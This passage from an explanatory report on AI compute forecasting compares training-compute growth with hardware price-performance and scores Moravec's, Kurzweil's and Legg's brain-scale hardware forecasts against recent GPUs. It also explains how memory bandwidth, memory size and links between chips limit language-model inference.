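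| Factor | Growth a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.35× | 4.5× |
| Spending on hardware | 2.2× | 54× |
| Length of the run | 1.4× | 5.4× |
| Training compute | 4.2× | 1,300× |

Spending here means the purchase price of the chips, not the cost of the run. The split agrees reasonably well with separate data from Pilz and colleagues, who found that the performance of the largest company-owned systems, measured at the highest speed their chips offer, grew 3.0× a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 4.2.

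If FLOP per dollar grows 1.35× a year and training compute grows 4.2×, a forecaster who applies the first rate to training compute would produce a forecast about 290 times too low after five years. The shortfall ranges from 140-fold to 700-fold if FLOP per dollar grows 1.35× to 1.49× a year and training compute grows 4× to 5×. The same forecaster would expect training runs a thousand times larger than today's in 23 years, when growth of 4.2× a year would produce them in less than five.

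OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If training compute had grown only as fast as price-performance, the largest run of March 2023 would have used 7 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4, which came out that month, took about 2 × 10^25, or 29 times as much. Epoch AI tested its own trend on the same two models and got 1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 at 4× growth a year and 3 × 10^25 at 5×. This test somewhat favors the trend, because the data used to fit it included GPT-4. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have estimated growth of about 3× to 7× a year, which gives roughly 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range still includes GPT-4's actual compute, while the price-performance forecast is far below it.

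The reverse substitution will matter once spending growth slows. Developers can't raise their budgets 2.2× a year forever, and if budgets and run lengths both levelled off, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. A forecaster who kept using 4.2× would then overestimate growth by a factor of about 3.1 each year.

### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's widely quoted *AI and compute* (May 2018) overshot in this way. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a factor of 7. The first version of the post, recorded in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline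 AI results* (2018), used a doubling time of 18 months, which gave a factor of 12.

OpenAI estimated the compute used in each training run either by counting operations or from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilization. Where OpenAI could apply both methods, they agreed well, with totals for AlexNet 7% apart. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and errors of this size hardly affect a 300,000-fold trend. OpenAI also distinguished the compute in one training run from the speed of a chip and the capacity of a data centre, and it attributed most of the growth to researchers using, and paying for, more chips at once.

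OpenAI expected that the trend could continue for "several more years", but warned that cost and physics would eventually limit it. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that the largest experiment would have to become ten times more expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years, because compute was getting cheaper only tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the price would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, in five to six years. Private companies would run out of money after about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, and that reaching the upper end would require the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold on top of the normal decline.

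The table extends the 3.4-month doubling from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017, and compares the result with the largest runs Epoch AI has recorded.

| Date | 3.4-month extrapolation | Largest known run | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 | 300× |
| March 2023 | 9 × 10^28 FLOP | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 | 4,500× |
| July 2025 | 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 50,000× |

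The extrapolation was 300 times too high within three years. GPT-4's run cost $40 million, far less than $200 billion. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a summary of its *Scaling AI* report that the compute of the largest models was growing more slowly by the start of the 2020s.

AlphaGo Zero is a doubtful starting point for the extrapolation. Most of its computing went into simulating games to learn from, and Epoch AI left it out of the 4.2× trend because including it and a sister program, AlphaGo Master, made earlier growth look faster and later growth slower. With both included, growth since 2018 is 3.3× a year. Epoch AI's current list puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's figure, perhaps because it no longer counts the simulated games. Starting instead from GNMT, a Google translation system that took 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP to train in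 2016, the same doubling time still overestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 2,400.

OpenAI's rate was accurate for the period it covered. Epoch AI's current figures also give a doubling time of about 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT. But the extrapolation did not account for why growth had been so fast. Early researchers trained on one to eight graphics processors, far fewer than they could have bought, so once they learned to use many chips at once, they could increase compute very quickly using hardware that already existed. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that this slack ran out at around 10^22 FLOP, when further growth began to require large dedicated clusters. In OpenAI's later analysis of older systems, the compute used for notable results doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012, which fits the idea that 2012 was a special moment.

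Language models went through a similar catch-up a few years later. The compute of notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, mostly because the field started small and reached the overall frontier around 2020. Since then, the compute of the largest language models has grown about 5× a year. A forecast that extended the 9.5× rate for five years would be about 25 times too high if growth continued at 5×.

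## Did brain-scale hardware arrive on time, and did human-level machines come with it?

Before anyone had a record of training compute to extrapolate, forecasters dated human-level machines from price-performance alone. Their argument runs in four steps.

1. Estimate how many operations per second a computer needs to do what a human brain does.
2. Extrapolate how many operations per second $1,000 will buy.
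3. Read off the year in which the second number reaches the first.
4. Treat that year as roughly when machines with human abilities will appear.

The first three steps produce a hardware forecast, which anyone can check against hardware prices. The fourth turns it into a forecast of capability. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil published the best-known versions of this argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware trends in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

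### The brain in operations per second

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina seems to make about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

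Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check would have supported a brain estimate ten times higher or lower almost as well.

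Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled getting 10^12 operations per second in the early 1970s by counting switching events in the brain, and 10^13 in the 1980s by scaling up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons. Scaling by volume instead raised the figure to 10^14. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he used the 10^13 figure and expected $10 million supercomputers to reach it before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. In the 1998 paper, he expected home computers to reach 10^14 before 2030.

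Kurzweil's target was a hundred or more times higher. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and in Edge's *The Singularity*, a talk from the same period, he expected $1,000 of computation to match it in about twenty years. By *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the figure was 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10^19 for one that reproduces the behaviour of every connection. He used the lower figure and gave a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

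S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula reaches 10^16 in 2023. Its growth rate rises over time because the exponent grows exponentially. Around 2023, price-performance in the formula grows about 2.1× a year.

### What $1,000 buys

Checking whether brain-scale hardware arrived on time requires a machine that a consumer can buy for about $1,000. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card cost $999 when it came out in January 2025. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* specifications list 10,752 cores at up to 2.62 GHz. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the card's peak is 2 × 10,752 × 2.62 billion, or 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

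| Forecast | Operations per second for $1,000 | Due | RTX 5080 against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 2030 | 5.6 times higher |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | before 2030 | 1.8 times lower |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | about 2020 | 360 times lower |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 2023 | 180 times lower |

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. US prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so $1,000 then corresponds to about $2,000 now. In early 2025 that would have bought an RTX 5090, which has a peak of about 10^14 FLOP/s. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090* (Zuhair, 2025) lists its launch price as $1,999. The 1988 supercomputer forecast also came true early. Moravec noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second.

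Moravec's forecast for the home computer was about right for neural networks, which suit graphics cards, but much too high for general-purpose computing. He took his MIPS figures from benchmark programs and considered them representative of the speed most software gets. The graphics card reaches its peak only on work that thousands of cores can share. A processor with sixteen of the 192-billion-FLOP/s cores described earlier peaks at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of Moravec's target, and most programs would get far less.

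Kurzweil's forecast fails on either count. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 narrows the 180-fold gap only to about 110-fold. Lower precision also narrows it, since the RTX 5080's matrix units do about four times as many operations in 16-bit numbers as the card does in ordinary 32-bit ones, and about sixteen times as many in 4-bit numbers. Even with 4-bit arithmetic, which Kurzweil did not have in mind, the card would be about eleven times short of 10^16 before adjusting for inflation. If price-performance grows 1.35× to 1.49× a year, closing the 180-fold gap will take 13 to 17 years from 2025, so the machine Kurzweil forecast for 2023 would arrive around 2038 to 2042.

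Consumers have recently been getting less arithmetic for their money. Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) put the best US price of an RTX 5080 at $1,256, which cuts the arithmetic per $1,000 by a fifth. It put the RTX 5090 at $4,288, more than double its launch price. TechSpot (2026) found that even the entry-level RTX 5050 cost 14% more across ten countries than in July.

### Price-performance from relays to chips

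Kurzweil argued that computing would keep getting cheaper after Moore's law ended. It had already done so through relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors before chips existed, so he expected a new technology to take over when chips ran out. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

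The most careful long-run test comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers 253 devices, from hand calculation to the computers of 2006, and estimates the cost of a standard unit of computation on each. He linked addition times for the early machines to benchmark programs for the later ones. Because errors can build up when measures are linked this way, he also timed a modern Dell computer on plain additions and multiplications. The result was within about 15% of his index, which spanned an improvement of several hundred billion-fold. The table converts his rates of cost decline into growth factors for price-performance.

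| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01× |
| 1945–55 | 1.57× |
| 1955–65 | 1.53× |
| 1965–75 | 1.44× |
| 1975–85 | 1.24× |
| 1985–95 | 2.10× |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84× |

Kurzweil was right that rapid growth in computing began before the chip and continued through several changes of technology. From 1945 to 1965, when computers used tubes and then separate transistors, computing per dollar grew by more than half each year. His claim of steady acceleration is less well supported. Nordhaus found almost no progress before a sharp break around 1944, whereas doubling every three years from 1910 would have produced a 3,000-fold gain by 1945. Nordhaus's data for those decades are sparse, and estimates for single machines differ by up to a factor of three, but errors that size could not hide a 3,000-fold gain. Growth then slowed for three decades, for reasons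 Nordhaus could not identify, before speeding up in the mid-1980s.

Kurzweil was writing near the end of the fastest decline in the cost of computation on record. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found that the cost kept falling quickly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Kurzweil's formula needed the decline to speed up. As he expected, price-performance kept improving through the move from ordinary processors to graphics chips, but much more slowly than his curve required.

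### How wide is the target?

Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 100 to 200, and later work has not settled which is closer. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), which he wrote for the research funder Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

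Carlsmith's preferred method is to count the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he thought the same range plausibly covers learning too.

Carlsmith also reworked Moravec's retina argument. The retina does more than detect edges and motion; for example, it can anticipate movement. Researchers can scale from the retina to the brain by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives factors from 10^3 to 10^6. Scaling up Moravec's own retina figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, while starting from neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10^16 to 10^20. Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper in 1998, had already estimated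 10^16 by counting signals between groups of neurons in the cortex.

The growth rate decides how much this uncertainty matters for a date. Starting from the RTX 5080 in January 2025, $1,000 buys each candidate brain in about the following year:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Growth of 1.35× a year | Growth of 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 2027 | 2026 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 2035 | 2029 |
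| 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 2050 | 2036 |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith's unlikely extreme) | 2081 | 2049 |

Moravec and Kurzweil both believed that price-performance was doubling about every year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date of brain-scale hardware by only 3.3 years, so they could reasonably treat the exact number as a detail. If price-performance grows 1.35× a year, the same error moves the date by nearly eight years.

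### Running a mind and training one

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing speed would give only the speed a machine needs to run human-level software, which someone must first develop. Carlsmith points out that in machine learning this development also takes hardware, because training a system means running it many times. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned from about 5 million games. An RTX 5080 working at peak speed for a year performs 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. The card would have needed about 11,000 years to do that training, or nearly 40,000 at a utilization of 0.3.

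Moravec anticipated part of this. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machine inside each robot, then copy the results. If the robot's computer matched his brain estimate of 10^14 operations per second, the factory's would run at 10^17. At that speed, training GPT-4 would take more than six years and training Grok 4 about 160 years. Moravec was right that training would be done on much larger computers, but his factor of 1,000 was too small. Kurzweil said in the Edge talk that the software was the more controversial half of his forecast, and he expected engineers to get much of it by studying the brain.

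Mistaking the computing speed needed to run a model for the computation needed to train it makes a forecast too early. Both men also used a consumer's budget instead of a laboratory's, which makes a forecast too late. Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, since nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. But a trained model serves many users at once, so a developer can spend far more on it. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million, 800,000 times Moravec's figure. If price-performance grows 1.35× a year, it would take 45 years for $1,000 to buy the same computing power.

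In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether the typical researcher's computer or the largest one sets the pace of AI, and whether funders should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec calculated that if the price of computing halved every year, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have human-level computing power in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million a year of computing each would have it in year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. AI companies later concentrated their computing on a few very large training runs and also hired large staffs.

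Moravec's account of AI's slow start also depends on spending. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, while the machines available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups used the gains to buy cheaper computers. So he knew that price-performance could improve without increasing the computing power used for AI, but he did not allow for growing budgets, which can make that computing power rise faster than price-performance.

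### Scoring the capability half

The 2010 date in Moravec's *Mind Children* is for the supercomputer. The book places robots that reason far better than people about half a century ahead, near 2038, and his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* gives 2040 for a robot with human intellect. Those dates are still ahead, but some critics already count his capability forecast as a failure. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) has an imaginary Moravec promise strong AI for around 2010, and Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes that processing power reached Moravec's 2010 level in 2008 without bringing human-level AI.

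His shorter-term forecasts are a fairer test. In the same article he expected that by 2010 there would be robots with lizard-like minds of 5,000 MIPS, able to dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Ordinary laptops had passed 5,000 MIPS by then, but the robots sold for homes were mostly vacuum cleaners. The hardware arrived on time without the expected abilities, even at a level of computing far below the human one.

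*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives 2029 as Kurzweil's date for machines that can do everything a human can. That prediction is still open, and it looks much less outlandish than it did in 2005, because AI systems now do a good deal of expert intellectual work. But they run in data centres that cost billions, and the $1,000 brain-scale computer that his argument relied on is more than a decade behind schedule.

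In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and predicted about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. Japan's Fugaku, a 2020 machine that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10^17, so his prediction was 2.5 times too high. Legg's most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025 and his expected year was 2028, with 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. He left these figures unchanged at the end of 2011. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he now sees a 50% chance of an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform by 2028, and that he expects the full range of human ability three to six years after that.

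Legg based his date on expected progress in algorithms rather than on the hardware trend. He thought computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was finding the right algorithms, though more computing would help with the search and make inefficient algorithms usable. He guessed that learning methods such as deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, would do the job of the brain's cortex within ten years. The commenter Carl Shulman objected that a 90% range of only 18 years was hard to justify when other experts disagreed, and Legg conceded that the few people he had asked were probably a biased sample.

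If machines with general human ability arrive around 2028, the date will support Moravec's broader claim that computing power sets the pace of AI, but it will be much weaker evidence for the arithmetic behind the classic forecasts. Kurzweil's formula gives about 5 × 10^16 for 2025, more than 500 times what the RTX 5080 delivers even after adjusting for inflation. If his 2029 date proved correct, it would mean that laboratory spending had made up for cheap computing that never came. One correct date would also be weak evidence for any particular estimate of the brain's computing power, because the plausible estimates give dates spread over decades. Legg would deserve more credit, since his supercomputer forecast was close and he named the kind of algorithm that later worked.

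## When does memory bandwidth, not arithmetic, set the limit?

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all forecast arithmetic speed. But a processor can only multiply numbers that have arrived from memory, and in many programs fetching them takes longer than multiplying them. The arithmetic units then sit idle most of the time, and a chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory bandwidth runs these programs no faster.

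Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson put this limit into one formula in *Roofline* (2009):

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

FLOP per byte is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves between memory and the processor. In the roofline model, a program's maximum speed rises in proportion to its FLOP per byte until it reaches the chip's peak. NVIDIA's H100 does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so memory bandwidth sets the limit for programs that do less than about 600 FLOP per byte. A program that does 60 FLOP per byte gets at most about a tenth of the advertised speed.

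Matrix multiplication can fall on either part of the graph, depending on the sizes of the matrices. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, give a formula for the operations and data movement in a matrix product. For two square matrices with n rows, it gives 2n/3 operations per number moved. With 8-bit numbers and 3,000 rows, that is 2,000 FLOP per byte, and the H100 can run at full speed. If the second matrix shrinks to a single column, the ratio falls to about 2 FLOP per byte, however large the first matrix is, and the H100 reaches about 0.3% of its peak. Training multiplies large matrices together, while a language model writing a reply to one user multiplies large matrices by single columns.

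### The memory wall

William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem in *Hitting the Memory Wall* (1995). They assumed that processors were getting 80% faster each year and memory chips only 7% faster, which would widen the gap about 180-fold in ten years. Processors hide some of the gap with a *cache*, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. If a share p of requests finds its data in the cache, then

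average access time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × memory time

As memory falls further behind the processor, cache misses come to dominate the average access time, even if the cache hit rate p is very close to 1. At least one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average access takes longer than five instructions, a faster processor no longer helps. Wulf and McKee expected computers to reach that point within about ten years.

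Single-thread speed grew more slowly than their 80% growth rate, especially after 2003, so the gap they described widened less than they expected. They were also measuring *latency*, the wait for one piece of data to arrive, whereas the memory wall in AI is mostly about bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives per second.

Amir Gholami and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that over twenty years, the peak FLOP/s of server processors tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6× and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4×. In total, arithmetic grew about 60,000×, memory bandwidth 100× and link bandwidth 30×. For a program already limited by memory bandwidth, a forecast based on peak FLOP/s would have overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 600 by the end of the period.

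### Writing for one user

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the model has to read all its parameters from memory again for every token. On an H100, a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each has to read 70 GB per token.

1. Reading the parameters once means moving 70 billion bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second this takes 21 milliseconds, so the chip can write at most 48 tokens a second.
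2. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 140 billion FLOP in all. At 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, the arithmetic would allow about 14,000 tokens a second.

The chip therefore uses about a three-hundredth of its arithmetic capacity. Storing the parameters in 4 bits each would halve the bytes moved and so double the limit to 96 tokens a second, even though the H100 has no special units for 4-bit arithmetic.

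The same calculation ranks chips differently from FLOP/s. In the table, the bandwidth and memory size of the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. NVIDIA designed the H20 for sale in China.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 96 | 57 |
| H100 | 2,000 | 3.35 | 80 | 48 |
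| H200 | 2,000 | 4.8 | 141 | 69 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 180 | 114 |

### Batching and the size of memory

Companies use *batching* to serve many users per chip. Once the parameters have reached the processor, it uses them to compute the next token for every user in the batch. With B users, the chip does about 2 × B FLOP for each byte of parameters, so an H100 would need about 300 users before arithmetic became the limit.

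An H100 usually runs out of memory long before it serves enough users at once for arithmetic to be the limit. The model stores a record of every token in a conversation, called the *KV cache*, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token. In a 70-billion-parameter model with the layout of Meta's Llama 3, the cache takes about 160 kilobytes per token at one byte per value, or 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The H100 has 10 gigabytes left after storing the parameters, enough for seven such users. It has to read the parameters and all seven caches at every step, which limits it to about 42 steps a second, or about 300 tokens a second in total, 2% of what its arithmetic would allow.

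The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, 43% more bandwidth and 61 gigabytes more memory. It has room for 54 users and can write about 1,800 tokens a second, six times as many as the H100. FLOP/s and bandwidth do not explain that ratio, and neither does the roofline formula, which has no term for memory size. Zhao and Liu argue that limited memory is why operators often find a chip using little of both its arithmetic capacity and its bandwidth. They propose using the gigabytes of memory each request needs alongside FLOP per byte.

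Operators can also spread a model over several chips, which reduces the H200's advantage. But adding chips for their memory leaves the FLOP per byte unchanged, so their arithmetic units mostly sit idle too.

### Reading the prompt

A model first reads the prompt, a phase called *prefill*. It processes all the prompt's tokens together, so one pass over the parameters serves thousands of them. For an 8,000-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model does about 16,000 FLOP per byte of parameters. The H100 takes over half a second to do the arithmetic and 0.02 seconds to load the parameters, so arithmetic sets the limit. In the *decode* phase, when the model writes its reply, memory bandwidth is the limit, and writing 1,000 tokens takes at least 21 seconds for a single user.

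Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both phases for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 is a *mixture of experts*: it has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. The hardware is a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000. While the rack waits for memory during one group's replies, it can use the idle arithmetic units to read the next group's prompts. The time for a batch of B users is then whichever is longer:

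- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
- moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Loading the parameters a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, and the users share that time. Loading and arithmetic take equal time at about 869 users. Bandwidth is the limit below that number and arithmetic is the limit above it, so improving the other one would not help. With 25,000-token prompts the crossover falls to 130 users, because the arithmetic for a prompt grows faster than the data movement. Whether bandwidth is the limit therefore depends on the request and the number of users as well as on the chip.

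*Speculative decoding* also moves the crossover. A small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each load of the parameters yields more than one token. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about threefold in writing speed and 1.6 to 2 times in total output. Because the chip does more arithmetic for every byte it moves, arithmetic becomes the limit with fewer users.

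Peak bandwidth needs a correction for utilization, just as peak FLOP/s does. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design, and found that the systems achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic but only 30% of their peak bandwidth. The 30% figure includes time lost on links between chips, which Epoch AI's model leaves out. The corrections cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

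Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens per second all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate. Its estimates were 20 billion for 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion for 25,000-token prompts and 500 million for 128,000-token prompts. Output differs by a factor of 40 even though total FLOP/s is the same in each case.

These estimates treat each request as a single turn, so the system processes every long prompt in full. AI agents that take many steps on one task can keep the KV cache between steps, which avoids most of the arithmetic but doesn't reduce the memory needed. In the coding and office tasks of the MLPerf Endpoints benchmark, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at an agent's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th, according to NVIDIA (2026). At 200,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model's cache would take 33 gigabytes for one agent. An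 H100 could not hold both the cache and the parameters. An H200 could, but the limit for that agent would fall from 69 tokens a second to 47.

### Links between chips

A model that spans many chips has to pass intermediate results between them at every step. SemiAnalysis measured B200 chips serving DeepSeek R1, a large mixture-of-experts model, at 941 tokens a second per chip in ordinary eight-chip servers and 4,130 in racks that link 72 chips. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article from a venture capital firm, cites this 4.4-fold gap between identical processors. The article also reports that AMD's MI355X served Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens a second per chip in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, on the same hardware, after programmers made three changes to an open-source inference program.

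The links between chips limit speed even for a single user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the memory-bandwidth ceiling of an eight-chip B200 server at 3,047 tokens a second for one user. Real speeds stay far below that because the chips also spend time waiting for one another, and faster memory doesn't shorten the wait.

### When FLOP/s understate the gain

FLOP/s overstate what a chip can do in the examples so far, but they can also understate how much a new chip improves on an older one. A rack of GB300 chips has 1.5 times the 4-bit FLOP/s of a GB200 rack, the same memory bandwidth and about 1.5 times the memory, and it costs 1.2 times as much to run. If arithmetic limited how fast the racks read prompts and bandwidth limited how fast they wrote responses, the GB300 could be at most 1.25 times better per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance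 & Perf per Dollar* reports a measured gain of up to 2.31 times per dollar on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis attributes the excess to the larger memory, which let the rack divide the work among its chips in a way that did not fit on the older rack.

NVIDIA's own comparisons show larger gaps. The company reports that GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200 servers, though each GB300 chip has only about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H200. In MLPerf Endpoints, its newer Vera Rubin chips generated about 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 on Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model.

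Part of the Rubin system's gain over the GB300 system comes from the required speed. The MLPerf comparison counts only settings in which each user gets at least 50 tokens a second. The GB300 system met that requirement with 48 requests at a time, and the Rubin system met it with 1,024. The GB300 system could serve more users at slower speeds. On the three models that NVIDIA tested, the gain per kilowatt ranged from 5 to 10 times. A company that processes documents overnight would see a smaller gain than one that runs live coding agents, so these ratios depend on the workload as well as the chip.

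### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI responded to these gaps with the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) explains that Epoch introduced the index because inference performance can improve far more than FLOP/s suggest.

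The index can distinguish between inference chips with equal arithmetic performance, such as the H100 and H200. Combined with sales data, it can also be used to estimate the capacity of all the chips sold so far. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for most of the difference, and Li expects the growth to slow.

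If both rates continued for three years, agent capacity would grow 97-fold and computing power 18-fold, so a forecaster who used FLOP/s growth to predict agent capacity would underestimate it by more than a factor of five. Extending the 4.6-fold annual growth in agent capacity is also risky, because buyers can replace older chips with linked Blackwell racks only once. The next gain after that has to come from another generation of hardware.

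Epoch AI's May model gives a lower growth rate for inference capacity, 3.4× a year. It holds the AI model and prompt length fixed and scales up today's systems by the growth in total arithmetic and total bandwidth. In the long run, whichever of the two grows more slowly limits capacity growth, and that was arithmetic. The model excludes gains from improvements in memory size or links, although the GB300 measurements suggest that these matter a good deal. The November figure also covers a single year in which Blackwell spread quickly. The two rates measure different things, so neither can safely replace the other.

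### Bandwidth per chip and bandwidth shipped

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI estimated the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips by multiplying quarterly shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. The total grew about 4.1× a year (90% interval: 4.0× to 4.5×) and reached roughly 70 million terabytes per second, equivalent to nine million B200s.

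The hardest part was separating the H100 from the H200, because NVIDIA reports their sales together. Epoch AI modelled the switch with an S-shaped curve fitted to six public clues, such as statements by NVIDIA's chief executive and reports from the research firm TrendForce. The fitted curve suggests that the H200 made up about 5% of their combined shipments in the second quarter of 2024 and about 85% three quarters later.

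Total memory bandwidth can grow 4.1× a year despite the memory wall. An older Epoch AI study, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, found that the bandwidth of individual chips doubled only about every four years, or 1.18× a year, while their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, or 1.35× a year. Most of the gap between 1.18× and 4.1× comes from a growing number of chips, which raises total arithmetic too.

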